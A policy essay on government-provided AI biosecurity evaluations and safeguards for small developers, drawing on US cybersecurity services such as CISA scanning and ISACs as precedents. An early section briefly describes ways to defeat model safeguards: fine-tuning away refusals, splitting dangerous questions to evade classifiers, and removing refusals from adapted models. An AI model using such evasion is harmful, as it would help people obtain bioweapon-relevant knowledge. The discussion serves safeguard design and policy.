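# Cybersecurity public services as precedents for shared AI biosecurity safeguards

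## Why might a government supply biosecurity safeguards to AI developers?

AI developers face growing pressure to show that their models will not help anyone make a biological weapon, which takes tests, software and specialist staff. A small developer, meaning a company or group that builds or adapts AI models without a large safety staff or budget, can seldom pay for all of that. One proposed remedy is public provision, in which a government or government-funded nonprofit supplies the tests, tools and guidance free or below cost. There is a precedent in cybersecurity, where the US government has for two decades scanned networks, backed centres that pool warnings of attacks and published security guides, mostly without charging users.

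### Evaluations and safeguards

A biosecurity evaluation tests how much a model could help someone cause biological harm, or how well its safeguards hold. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that a computer can usually grade, so a developer can rerun it on each new model. Red-teaming takes more labour because experts play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading Western AI developers, also lists controlled studies, in which one group works with the model and another with ordinary tools such as internet search. These studies measure uplift, which is how much more able a person is to cause harm with the model than with other available resources.

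A biosecurity safeguard is a measure that makes a model less useful for causing biological harm. Developers can remove hazardous texts from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, run a classifier (a second model that reads questions and answers and blocks the dangerous ones), or limit who may use the model. None of these is fully reliable. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), data filtering is difficult because the same biology can help someone design a vaccine or alter a pathogen. Further training on harmful material can undo refusals. An attacker can evade a classifier by breaking one dangerous question into several harmless-looking ones, and the same classifier may block legitimate scientists. Developers therefore combine several safeguards and hope that they do not all fail in the same way.

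A developer needs a way to test safeguards as well as the safeguards themselves, partly because a model's test score is hard to interpret without knowing which safeguards are in place. SecureBio, the nonprofit that published *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, combines a model's results on several benchmarks, from troubleshooting laboratory work to writing code for lab machinery, into one score. Scores have risen over successive generations of models, but some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their developers added safeguards that make them refuse risky biology questions. A low score can therefore mean either that a model lacks the knowledge or that it refuses to answer, and an attacker who gets past the refusals can still obtain the knowledge. Evaluators usually measure capability before the developer adds safeguards, then test the safeguards separately.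 BioTIER, which SecureBio offers as an example of a safeguard test, checks whether a model keeps declining dangerous requests after heavy rewording while still answering harmless ones.

### The moat argument and its reply

Rules that require this work would cost small developers more, relative to their size, than large ones. Suppose a law required every AI developer to spend $1 million a year on biosecurity testing. A firm with $10 million in annual revenue would spend 10% of it on testing, while a firm with $10 billion would spend 0.01%. A rule is called a regulatory moat when its fixed costs, which do not grow with the size of the business, protect large incumbents from smaller rivals.

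How much this matters depends on the cost, which varies enormously. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, reports that California's economists estimated a risk assessment under the state's privacy law would take a firm 120 hours in the first year, at an average of $56.40 an hour. That comes to about $6,800, a small expense even for the $10 million firm. An uplift study with human participants costs far more. Provos (2026), in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, notes that one recent randomised trial had 153 participants and ran for eight weeks. A ten-person start-up could hardly repeat that for every model it ships.

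Security engineer Niels Provos argues that a legal framework proposed by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, would protect it from competitors. Under the framework, some developers would face outside evaluation, recurring reports and, at worst, court orders that pause their deployments. It would cover models whose training takes more than 10^25 computing operations, if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Provos concedes that thresholds like these spare small labs, but objects that a well-funded challenger would cross them just as it becomes a serious rival, and that the spending test could catch a lab that has no revenue yet. Anthropic already pays for safety teams, lawyers and evaluators, so Provos argues that a law making them compulsory would turn its existing overhead into a barrier for everyone else.

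Incumbents have sometimes acknowledged that regulation is harder on smaller firms. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, said that a company of Facebook's size has the resources to follow extra rules, which would be "harder for a smaller company getting started" (quoted by Nick Gillespie in Reason's *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!*, 2026). Stout (2026) raises a related worry in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, arguing that a ban on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, alter and run, would legally protect a small group of US firms from competition.

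For the smallest developers, though, the moat is still mostly a prediction. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, finds that neither state's law aims at small developers. Both apply only to models whose training takes more than 10^26 operations, and both reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Every developer above the computing threshold, regardless of revenue, must publish a transparency report with each new model. Both laws count expert-level help with a biological weapon among the catastrophic risks that developers must address, but neither prescribes a particular test. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier-AI law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

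One objection to exempting small developers from safeguard requirements is that they can also cause large harm. Steven Adler, who once led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, makes this argument in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* (2025). DeepSeek, a Chinese company much smaller than OpenAI, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 reasoning model four months after OpenAI previewed it. Anthropic tested DeepSeek's model and found few if any guardrails against bioweapons requests, although the model was not yet very capable in that area. Adler acknowledges that Anthropic, as a competitor, has some incentive to report this.

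DeepSeek, however, is small only compared with OpenAI. A frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimates that five to ten US firms build them. If the hazard came only from training such systems, small firms could safely be exempt from the rules.

A start-up can raise risk by modifying an existing model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes how this can happen. The developer may deliberately remove the model's refusals. Or the developer may improve the model for a legitimate use and also make it better at a harmful one, without enough information about the original model to notice. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) adds that an AI agent combined with a specialised biological tool may have capabilities that do not show up when either is tested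 alone. A three-person company that combines the two could therefore need an evaluation that neither supplier ran.

Williams and colleagues also accept the cost argument, since regulation can burden smaller actors disproportionately. They propose starting with voluntary guidance and with duties on the companies that build the original models, and holding direct rules for adapters in reserve. Public provision is another way to limit the burden on small developers, who would run the tests and install the safeguards while the government paid most of the cost.

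### Why the market might not supply enough

Governments do not normally give away things that firms could buy, and the usual justification for doing so is market failure. *Understanding Cyber Market Failures* (Healey, Kaplan and McNeill, 2025) examines several kinds of market failure in cybersecurity.

One reason is that misuse of AI models can harm third parties, which economists call a negative externality. In October 2016, teenage hackers used malware called Mirai to take over hundreds of thousands of webcams and similar devices, then used them to knock out large parts of the internet in North America. The attack might have failed if the owners had changed their default passwords or the manufacturers had built in better security, but neither group bore the cost of the outage. A developer whose model helped someone start an epidemic would likewise pay for only a small part of the damage.

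Missing information is another reason. Healey and colleagues borrow the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which the seller knows the car's condition and the buyer does not. Even an expert buyer cannot easily tell whether software is secure, so buyers choose on price and sellers do not bother with security. Customers comparing AI models probably cannot judge their biosecurity any more easily, unless an independent evaluator publishes results.

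A government might also supply safeguards that are public goods, which one person can use without leaving less for others and which nobody can be prevented from using. Security is partly a public good because one firm's precautions often protect its neighbours, who can then free ride, enjoying the protection without paying for it. *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes underinvestment in both public health and cybersecurity to this problem, and proposes a national system for measurement and coordinated response. A published set of biosecurity tests would be a public good in the strict sense. Every developer could use it, and no single start-up could recover the cost of writing it.

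These failures call for different remedies. Free tests address the problems of public goods and missing information well, but they do much less about harm to third parties. A developer that bears little of the harm has little reason to install even a free filter if it annoys customers. For that problem, Healey and colleagues turn to incentives and legal liability. Public provision seems to complement rules more than replace them.

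In the Mercatus Center's *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure*, Eli Dourado argues that an externality does not by itself prove a market failure, that the alleged failures in cybersecurity are much smaller than they look, and that naive regulation could do more harm than good. Healey and colleagues concede that the literature consists mostly of anecdotes and examples. Private parties can also supply public goods, and Stout gives open-source software as an example. SecureBio, a nonprofit, built its index as a shared measure without any law requiring it. By contrast, Athey, Gandal and Moore (2025) argue in *Systemic Cyber Risk* that policymakers who provide digital public goods can both improve security and lower the barriers to entry for new firms. The hope for AI biosecurity is similar, though Athey and colleagues are writing about cybersecurity, defence and industry at large.

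### The security poverty line

Some firms want to protect themselves but lack the money or staff to do so. In 2011 the security analyst Wendy Nather coined the term "security poverty line" for the point below which an organisation cannot afford adequate security. Nather's blog post *The Security Poverty Line, and junk food* (Idoneous Security, 2011) says that $2,000 would then buy mostly firewalls, antivirus software and a scanner that lists faults the owner has no money to fix. Nather thought free software would not solve the problem, because somebody has to install and maintain it, and a dentist's office employs nobody who can. Nather wanted hands-on help, perhaps as a community service, from people who would fit their advice to what a poor organisation could do.

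According to *Buying down risk* (Herr, Morgus and colleagues, 2022), schools, local governments and start-ups struggling to get a product to market can fall below the cyber poverty line. The paper cites a 2019 British survey in which 36% of small and medium-sized firms placed themselves below it. One organisation's weak security can also expose others. Attackers reached the cash registers of the retailer Target through a small heating and ventilation contractor, despite Target's own defences. In such cases security is a weakest-link good, a shared benefit whose level depends on the least protected participant.

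Herr and colleagues also warn that money or free expertise alone does not fix bad technology or bad incentives. A small AI developer could easily end up like the owner of Nather's scanner, learning from a free benchmark that its model gives dangerous answers but having nobody on staff who knows how to prevent them.

### What "free" costs the supplier

Services that are free to users can cost the supplier very different amounts. A published framework costs no more to supply when more people read it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards, offers one such framework as a free download. Its Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary guide to managing cyber risk.

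A centre that pools threat information is closer to what economists call a club good, because its members share the benefit and it can exclude outsiders. An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a member organisation that does this for one sector, such as banking. The federal government began urging the private sector to set up such centres in 1998, and a Multi-State ISAC came to serve state, local, tribal and territorial governments. ISAC fees can deter smaller businesses, according to an older opinion article in The Hill.

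Scans and assessments use staff time or computing for every user, so the supplier's costs grow with demand. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps governments and critical infrastructure operators defend their networks. Its best-known free service, Cyber Hygiene scanning, automatically and repeatedly checks an organisation's internet-facing systems for known weaknesses. The service is open to governments and critical infrastructure organisations based in the United States, according to CISA's *Cyber Hygiene Services* page.

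Expert visits cost much more to repeat than automated scans, so a government that offers them soon has to choose whom to help. CISA (2025) lets any entity download its open-source security tools, while its shared services for critical infrastructure go first to high-risk sectors and depend on annual funding from Congress. Access to biosecurity safeguards would probably follow the same pattern. A government could publish a guide or a benchmark for every developer in the country at almost no extra cost, but a red-team exercise needs people who understand both pathogens and language models, and few people do.

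Most of the evidence on how the cybersecurity services perform comes from infrastructure operators and local governments, so applying it to AI start-ups requires inference. In 2025, CISA listed energy, water, communications, healthcare and transportation as the sectors for its shared services, and did not mention AI developers. The task also differs, because a water utility that signs up for a scan is protecting its own network, whereas an AI start-up would be looking for dangers in the product it sells.

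## What did free network scanning achieve?

CISA counts the weaknesses it finds in each Cyber Hygiene scan of an organisation. Enrolment roughly doubled between 2022 and 2024, and enrolled organisations halved the time they took to repair critical flaws. It is much less clear that the scans caused the faster repairs, because CISA's main report on the scans has no comparison group.

### How a scan works

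To enrol, an organisation emails CISA, lists the internet addresses it wants scanned and signs some documents. CISA confirms a schedule and sends a notice before the first scan. CISA says scanning usually begins within three business days of sign-up and the first report arrives within two weeks.

The scanner examines the organisation's machines from outside, where an attacker would start. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency that recommends the service to businesses, CISA uses commercial scanning software to check each machine for known vulnerabilities and weak settings. The scan covers only public, static IPv4 addresses (unchanging internet addresses in the older, still very common format), so it does not check a laptop inside the office network. CISA also offers a separate scan of public web applications, with monthly reports.

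According to a CISA fact sheet, the agency scans again 12 hours after finding a critical flaw, 24 hours after a high-severity one, four days after a medium one, six days after a low one, and a week after a scan that finds nothing. Frequent rescanning also lets CISA estimate when a flaw disappears.

Each week the organisation gets a report of all findings and recommended fixes. CISA sends a separate alert if something urgent turns up in between, such as a flaw that attackers are already using. In *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency(CISA) Cyber Hygiene scan services* (2021), Valerie Smith, whose university had used the service for almost a year, described it to colleagues elsewhere as essentially Nessus, a commercial scanner, plus a weekly PDF with good charts. Smith really liked it, and said people were a little quicker to fix a flaw when told that the Department of Homeland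 Security, CISA's parent department, considered it critical.

The organisation has to repair the faults itself. A university with a security team can easily do this, but the dentist's office from Nather's essay is little better off, because it has a list of faults and nobody to fix them.

### Could an AI start-up enrol?

CISA describes eligibility in more than one way. Its service page invites only governments and critical infrastructure organisations, but CISA's *Cyber Hygiene Helps Organizations Mitigate Ransomware-Related Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes vulnerability scanning as "available to any organization". The fact sheet opens CISA's assessments to public and private organisations, but warns that availability is limited and that CISA sets priorities among requests. The FTC's advice is for businesses in general and points undecided owners to a sample report.

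An AI start-up has a reasonable case even on the narrow wording, because information technology is one of the sixteen sectors that the US government counts as critical infrastructure. The sectors cover much of the economy, so a small retail or food firm could make a similar argument. A small company that asked would therefore probably qualify, though it might wait behind a hospital or a water utility.

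Many start-ups own no servers and rent computing from a cloud provider, often at addresses that change, so they may have few static addresses to submit for scanning. The scan also would not test their models.

### Which flaws come first

A scan can find far more vulnerabilities than a small IT team can fix. *More than 800 vulnerabilities resolved through CISA ransomware notification pilot* (Greig) reports that CISA had found more than three million known vulnerabilities for its participants since 2022, or roughly 400 for each of the approximately 7,600 organisations enrolled at the time. Attackers use only a small share of known vulnerabilities, so CISA keeps a public list of those they have used, called known exploited vulnerabilities. On average, there is about one listed vulnerability showing for every two enrolled organisations at any given time, which is far more manageable.

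CISA created the list in 2021, along with a directive that gave federal agencies deadlines for fixing the flaws on it. Agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for being late, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. By the end of 2025 the list held 1,484 flaws. About a third of each year's additions had been public for a year or more, according to heise online's *CISA catalog of attacked vulnerabilities grew by 20 percent in 2025*. A flaw that an organisation has safely ignored for years can therefore suddenly become urgent. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions in 2026 up to 27 November, 45% more than its figure for 2025.

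In October 2023, CISA added a column to the list for flaws that criminals use in ransomware campaigns, in which they lock a victim's files and demand payment. It did so as part of the warning programme described below (CISA, 2023).

In June 2026 CISA changed how federal agencies must use the list. A vulnerability's presence on it is now one of four criteria that set the repair deadline. The others are whether the affected system faces the public internet, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack gives them. In the worst combination, an agency has three days, according to Kristen Smith's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (2026). CISA gave agencies 180 days to meet the new timelines. One reason CISA (2026) gives for the change is that AI may further shorten the time between a fix's release and the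 first attacks on unpatched systems.

These deadlines bind only federal civilian agencies. The law-firm alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) explains that they do not apply even to federal contractors, though agencies must review their contracts with those that run agency systems. Everyone else gets the list as advice, so the service can rank a water utility's problems but cannot make the utility act on them.

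A list of flaws that attackers have already used always lags behind the attackers. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* cites an estimate from Google's threat researchers that in 2025 attackers began using a flaw, on average, seven days before a fix came out. Scanning for known flaws doesn't help during that week. Qualys sells products for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, so it has some reason to stress the danger, but the estimate is Google's. Scanning makes more sense against less sophisticated attackers. A CISA review of fiscal years 2024 and 2025, summarised in *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates* from NASCUS, which represents state credit union regulators, found that many attackers look for simple, known flaws rather than use advanced techniques.

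### The 2025 adoption report

In January 2025 CISA reported on how widely critical infrastructure organisations had adopted its Cybersecurity Performance Goals, 37 voluntary practices first published in October 2022. The data came from organisations enrolled in Cyber Hygiene scanning between August 2022 and August 2024, when enrolment reached 7,791.

Several results were encouraging. The average number of exploitable services per organisation fell from 12 to about 8. These are programs, such as remote-access tools, that accept connections from the internet and that attackers often use to get in. Average repair time fell from 60 days to 30. Cybersecurity Dive reports that repair times improved by 50% for critical flaws and 25% for high-severity ones, so that fall probably describes the critical flaws alone. Even 30 days is a long time to leave a flaw open when attackers are using it.

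The results were also uneven. Exploitable services fell by 79% at private organisations but rose by about 95% at state and local governments. Only 2% of enrolled organisations used all three of the email protections that CISA recommends, which guard mainly against forged messages. Industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps and other machinery, were still often reachable from the internet, particularly at government organisations, according to SC Media's *CISA’s Cyber Hygiene enrollment in the upswing*. CISA nonetheless counted government services and facilities among the four sectors where its partnerships had helped most, which is odd given these results.

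Enrolment grew by 101%, from 3,874 to 7,791, not by the 201% that CISA reported and SC Media repeated. The final total is 201% of the starting total, and somebody evidently reported that ratio as growth. Cybersecurity Dive avoided the mistake by writing that enrolment had "nearly doubled".

The starting number is uncertain as well. *Cybersecurity Performance Goals*, an earlier analysis by CISA officials Radesky, Beach and Colombo, gave the enrolment for August 2022 as 4,297, not 3,874. The later report may have left out some participants that did not count as critical infrastructure. From 4,297, growth would be 81%, which is still fast for a voluntary programme.

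### Did the scanning cause the improvement?

The average number of exploitable services per organisation could have fallen without anyone fixing anything. Suppose the original 3,874 organisations still had 12 services each in 2024, and the 3,917 newcomers arrived with 4 each, perhaps because they were smaller. The average over all 7,791 would then be 8, almost exactly what CISA reported. Newcomers might instead have arrived with years of neglected problems, which would have hidden real progress among the older participants. Because the group doubled in size, the average alone cannot distinguish these cases.

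New enrolments can also distort totals. Multiplying the averages by enrolment gives a programme-wide total of about 46,000 exploitable services in 2022 and 62,000 in 2024. If the 95% rise among state and local governments is a total, new enrolments could explain much of it, and the typical town may have been no worse off. The 79% fall at private organisations is harder to explain this way, because new enrolments would push a total up.

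Radesky and colleagues had a better design in their earlier analysis. They followed nearly 3,500 organisations that had all enrolled before April 2022, so newcomers could not distort the trend. The average number of listed flaws per organisation fell by nearly half, from 0.58 in April 2022 to 0.30 in June 2023. The average had already dropped to 0.49 when the performance goals came out in October 2022, though Radesky and colleagues linked the steady decline to the goals' publication. The decline then sped up from about 0.015 a month to about 0.024, so the goals may have helped a bit. But CISA was doing other things in those months, including starting its ransomware warnings and running a campaign called Shields Up that urged organisations to be on their guard.

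Exposure of services to the internet barely changed in the same group. The share of organisations with internet-accessible FTP, an old file-transfer method, fell from 20.0% to 18.8%. The share exposing remote desktop, a frequent way in for ransomware gangs, went from 9.3% to 9.2%, and the share exposing SMB, which computers use to share files, rose from 6.1% to 6.5%. A plausible guess is that organisations apply patches more readily than they switch off services their staff use. Installing an update may take an afternoon, while removing remote desktop means finding another way for people to work from home.

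The evidence from new participants comes closest to showing an effect. Radesky and colleagues found that newly enrolled organisations reduced their exposure by 20% on average within three months. Since organisations joined in different months, a general trend in security would not produce a drop just after each one joined. CISA also advertises a typical 40% reduction in risk within the first year, without explaining on its service page how it measured risk. However, organisations that had been enrolled for longer were also improving. The fixed group's fall from 0.58 to 0.30 works out at about 13% every three months. The 13% and 20% figures use different measures, so the gap between them is weak evidence, but it suggests that enrolment may account for only part of the 20%.

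Self-selection is harder to deal with. An organisation that enrols has someone who heard about the service, read the documents and got them signed. That person may also have just secured a bigger security budget, or may be responding to a break-in. In either case, the scans might record an improvement that would have happened without them.

CISA also inferred adoption from what its scanner could detect. The report tracks six of the 37 goals, mostly ones visible from outside an organisation, such as encryption, email settings and whether a website has a security.txt file, which lists where researchers can report a flaw. A scanner cannot detect whether staff keep backups or would fall for a fraudulent email. It also cannot determine whether a weak service disappeared because the organisation fixed it, moved it to an address that was not on the list, or blocked the scanner.

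Even if the scans caused every repair, the figures would show less exposure, not fewer successful attacks. The 74% rise in global ransomware attacks from 2022 to 2023, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, reveals very little about a few thousand American organisations, most of which might have fared worse without the service. The adoption report does not compare the rate of break-ins at enrolled organisations with the rate at similar ones outside the programme, which would be more useful.

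A fairer test would not be very hard to build. Much of what the scanner detects is visible to anyone on the internet, so researchers could follow a matched group of organisations that never enrolled. Because its capacity was limited, CISA could also have scanned organisations on a waiting list in random order and compared those scanned first with those still waiting. Qualys, a security company, holds more than a billion records of repairs to listed flaws, from over 10,000 organisations between 2022 and 2025. Those organisations are mostly paying customers, so they would make a demanding comparison.

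### Ransomware warnings

A 2022 law also requires CISA to look for systems with weaknesses that ransomware gangs commonly use and to notify the owners. It started doing so in January 2023, through a task force it leads with the FBI. Regional staff phone or email the owner and may offer some help. According to CISA's *Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot (RVWP)*, the notice identifies the device's make, model and internet address, explains how CISA found the problem and gives advice on fixing it. SecurityWeek points out that recipients do not have to follow the advice.

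Greig reports that CISA sent 1,754 of these notices in 2023. In 852 cases, or 49%, the owner then patched the device, otherwise protected it or took it offline. Government bodies, including schools and universities, received 641 notices and healthcare organisations received 440, together more than 60% of the total.

The effect of the notices must be smaller than 49%, because some owners would have fixed their devices anyway. For a rough comparison, the phone company Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws detected on their systems, and that repairs were taking longer than before (Sultan, 2026, *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*). Verizon's figure covers a later period and different organisations, and it counts only complete fixes, whereas CISA also counts devices that owners have unplugged. CISA's notices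 also concern flaws that owners have particular reason to fear. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that a call from a named official about one specific device prompts more fixes than a line in a weekly report.

Calls like these take staff time, while the automated scan takes little. CISA made 1,754 notices a year, or about seven per working day for the entire country. CISA also believes the programme deters ransomware gangs by making vulnerable systems harder to find, but the counts of notices and repairs do not measure deterrence.

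### How many eligible organisations signed up?

By June 2025 CISA was scanning 750 state government entities and nearly 5,000 local ones, according to its figures in StateTech's *New CISA Data Highlights Agency’s Value to States, Localities* (2025). Just over 330 state entities and nearly 1,250 local ones were using its web application scan.

That is a large programme, but most eligible public bodies had not joined. The Multi-State ISAC, the threat-sharing centre for state and local governments, served over 19,000 organisations in 2025, according to the Center for Internet Security's *2025 Year in Review*. Some eligible bodies surely do not belong to it, so at least 19,000 were eligible for scanning. Scanning therefore reached at most about 30% of eligible state and local organisations, more than two years after enrolment began to climb rapidly.

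The private share is probably lower, though nobody can calculate it without a count of eligible firms. Enrolment across all sectors was growing by about 160 organisations a month up to August 2024. At that pace it would have reached roughly 9,400 by June 2025, with state and local bodies making up about three-fifths. The rest, fewer than 4,000, would include federal agencies and every private hospital, bank, manufacturer and telephone company in the programme. That is a modest share of American business for a free service that takes only a few forms to join.

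Election offices show that outreach can make a difference. According to CISA's summary of its work in 2024, it sent weekly scan reports to almost 1,000 election organisations that year, after hiring staff with a combined total of over 200 years of experience in running and securing elections. County election clerks would recognise these staff as colleagues.

Some private firms may also worry about who will see a bad result. Puerto Rico's Office of the Insurance Commissioner tells the companies it regulates about the service and assures them that CISA will not send the office their scan results. The report goes only to the contact the company registered.

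The June 2026 directive requires federal agencies to maintain Cyber Hygiene scanning access and to confirm their exposed addresses every quarter. Enrolment is voluntary for everyone else. Cybersecurity Dive's *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (2026) lists the free assessments that CISA ended that August, and scanning was not among them.

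## Who gains when threat information is pooled?

Cyber Hygiene scanning finds an organisation's own weaknesses, while ISACs pass on news of attacks on other organisations. The members that receive a warning get most of the benefit, while the member that sends it takes on some legal and reputational risk. Small organisations can therefore gain a lot from pooling, as long as better-equipped members keep reporting and someone at the small organisation has time to act on the alerts.

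### From a member's report to an alert

ISACs date from the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998). According to the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), the directive described a private body that would gather information on threats, vulnerabilities and intrusions, analyse it, sanitise it and send it to the industry. Financial firms formed one of the earliest ISACs, FS-ISAC. In early 2000 an existing coordinating centre for telecommunications took on the same role, and technology companies founded IT-ISAC that year.

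Suppose a small bank finds that malware from an email attachment an employee opened is contacting an unfamiliar internet address. The bank sends FS-ISAC the address and the file's fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Both are threat indicators, or data that signals an attack. FS-ISAC staff can compare them with submissions from other members, companies and governments, and then issue an alert. Under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, the alert does not name the bank. Other members can block the address before the same email reaches them.

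Each alert also carries a Traffic Light Protocol colour that shows how widely recipients may share it. Members may not send amber or red items outside the membership. A source can choose red when misuse of the information could damage somebody's privacy or reputation, according to FS-ISAC's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations*.

Government gets less of the pooled information than members do. FS-ISAC promises in *Incident Response* never to give a member's intelligence to public bodies without that member's approval, and to remove identifying details when needed. It applies similar rules in a separate forum for central banks and regulators. FS-ISAC's *CERES Operating Rules* list trust that a submission will pose "no competitive threat" as a cornerstone of sharing in that forum.

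Besides relaying indicators, IT-ISAC sends its members daily reports, tracks more than 10,000 ransomware incidents and keeps over 250 playbooks on how particular attackers work. A company with one overworked administrator may find these more useful than a long list of malicious addresses, because analysts have already sorted the information.

### What membership costs

Health-ISAC bases its dues on revenue. An organisation with less than $100 million a year pays $2,400, one with $100 billion or more pays $95,000, and both get the same benefits. The largest members pay about 40 times as much as the smallest, but a much smaller share of their revenue. A clinic group with $10 million in revenue spends 0.024% of it on dues, about 250 times the share that a $100 billion company spends.

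Water utilities pay much less. According to WaterISAC's *Membership*, dues for 2026 start at $125 for a utility serving 3,300 people or fewer and reach $11,800 for a combined water and wastewater system serving 1.5 million or more. That is nearly 4 cents a person at 3,300 people and less than 1 cent at 1.5 million. A utility can give any number of employees access and try the service free for 60 days.

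IT-ISAC sells different levels of service. An undated brochure lists membership packages at $3,000, $8,000 and $25,000. The cheapest lets a company send two people to the weekly technical meeting and join one special interest group. The most expensive lets it send ten people and join unlimited groups. FS-ISAC also has tiers, and members in the lower ones pay extra for some things that the top tier includes.

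Some centres make special arrangements for small members. FS-ISAC's *Community Institution and Association Council (CIAC)* (2021) describes a group solely for smaller banks and credit unions. Through the end of 2026, WaterISAC and the National Rural Water Association are offering a free year of membership to the association's member utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people and have not already joined WaterISAC. Utilities may have to pay normal dues afterwards. By contrast, after the state and local ISAC lost federal money, its members had to sign up for paid membership by 30 September 2025 or lose access, according to CIS's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*.

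For most firms, staff time probably costs more than the dues, and free membership would not remove that cost. An employee who reads alerts for half an hour each working day spends about 125 hours a year on them. At $56.40 an hour, the rate California's economists assumed for their risk assessments, that time costs about $7,000, more than twice the entry price of Health-ISAC or IT-ISAC.

An AI start-up could not join most of these information-sharing centres. Health-ISAC admits only organisations with a stake in the health sector, and WaterISAC is for utilities and the people who work with them. At least until someone builds the proposed AI-ISAC, the nearest fit is IT-ISAC, which admits only private companies, so a university laboratory that releases models could not join.

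### Why companies hold back

Suppose one member of a 100-member centre detects a new attack. Reporting it would cost that member $1,000 in staff time, legal review and risk of embarrassment. The other 99 would save an average of $50 each by blocking the attack early, or $4,950 in total, so the group would come out $3,950 ahead. But the member that found the attack already knows about it, so it gains nothing by reporting and will keep quiet if it considers only its own costs.

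If every member faces this choice once a year and all of them report, each pays $1,000 and receives 99 warnings worth $50 apiece, leaving it $3,950 better off than if nobody reported. Any one member would do even better by staying silent while the rest report, since it would collect $4,950 and pay nothing. Every member has this incentive, so the centre can end up with no reports. Recruiting more members does not help, because with 1,000 members a report would be worth $49,950 to the others but still nothing to its sender.

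Membership dues do not correct this. Health-ISAC's dues depend on revenue, WaterISAC's on population and IT-ISAC's on the package, and none of their published rates includes a discount for members that report threats.

The model leaves out the fact that the same people deal with each other year after year, which is probably what keeps ISACs going. Members meet in committees and special interest groups, and others may stop confiding in a company that never contributes. A company that reports an attack may also get help understanding it. Anonymity makes reporting safer but weakens these incentives, because members cannot tell which companies to thank and which never report.

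Free-riding by a small member may do no harm. A warning is as useful to a city's utility when a village's utility reads it too. The village has perhaps one person looking after its computers and will rarely spot a new attack first, so it has little to withhold. The harm comes from organisations that see new attacks and don't share them. Charging the village would mostly keep it out, although as a member it would take up some of the analysts' time with questions. WaterISAC's free year for rural utilities makes sense for this reason.

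### Automated Indicator Sharing

CISA has run a free alternative, Automated Indicator Sharing, since 2016. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), a participant signs an agreement, sets up a server that connects to CISA's, and links that server to its own security equipment. When someone uploads an indicator, CISA's server sends it to the other participants in real time, and their equipment can act on it without a person reading it.

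CISA removes the sender's identity from each indicator, and software checks the indicator for personal information and sends doubtful ones to a human reviewer. The indicators go into three collections: one for federal agencies, a public one open to every participant, and a much smaller one for outside organisations that sign an additional agreement.

The yearly figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. The indicator counts include defensive measures, which are suggested ways to block or detect a threat.

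| Year | Participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

Participation fell by 65% from its peak in 2020. The auditors blamed inadequate outreach by CISA, which began work on a new recruitment strategy only in September 2024. Some of the fall in 2023 may also have come from participants who never moved to the new version of the system after CISA switched off the old one that May.

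The number of threat indicators shared has depended mostly on one contributor at a time. In 2022, a federal agency that had shared about nine million indicators stopped contributing, and the total fell by more than 90%. In March 2024, a private cybersecurity platform joined and began sharing data from its own customers. That year, the platform supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one.

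Even the 2024 recovery is smaller than it looks. The total of 10.3 million adds three collections together, and the platform supplied about 4.4 million indicators to each of the public and federal collections. These are very probably the same indicators counted twice, so the number of distinct indicators was closer to five million than ten. Without the platform, the public collection would have held about 545,000 indicators, only slightly more than the 514,000 in 2023, while the federal collection would still have grown from about 525,000 to about 900,000.

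This is roughly what the free-rider model predicts. The platform already collects data from many customers and can forward it automatically, so each extra report takes almost no effort. Most others contribute little, but some may have nothing to contribute. CISA officials told the auditors that some federal bodies did not think they could produce indicators that others lacked, and that some did not want to spend staff time preparing them. Agencies were also reluctant to put information into the public collection, and some preferred to share only with other agencies.

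Running the feed costs CISA about $1 million a month on average, or about $114,000 a year for each of its 105 participants. That is more than Health-ISAC charges a company with $100 billion in revenue. A feed costs much the same to run however many organisations read it, so if the budget was the same in 2020, when there were more participants, the cost was about $39,000 each. The cost per organisation reached is lower than the cost per participant, because CISA relays the data to some agencies that do not connect directly, and some participants are ISACs, which can pass warnings to their own members. It is unclear how much lower, because the number of these indirect users is unknown.

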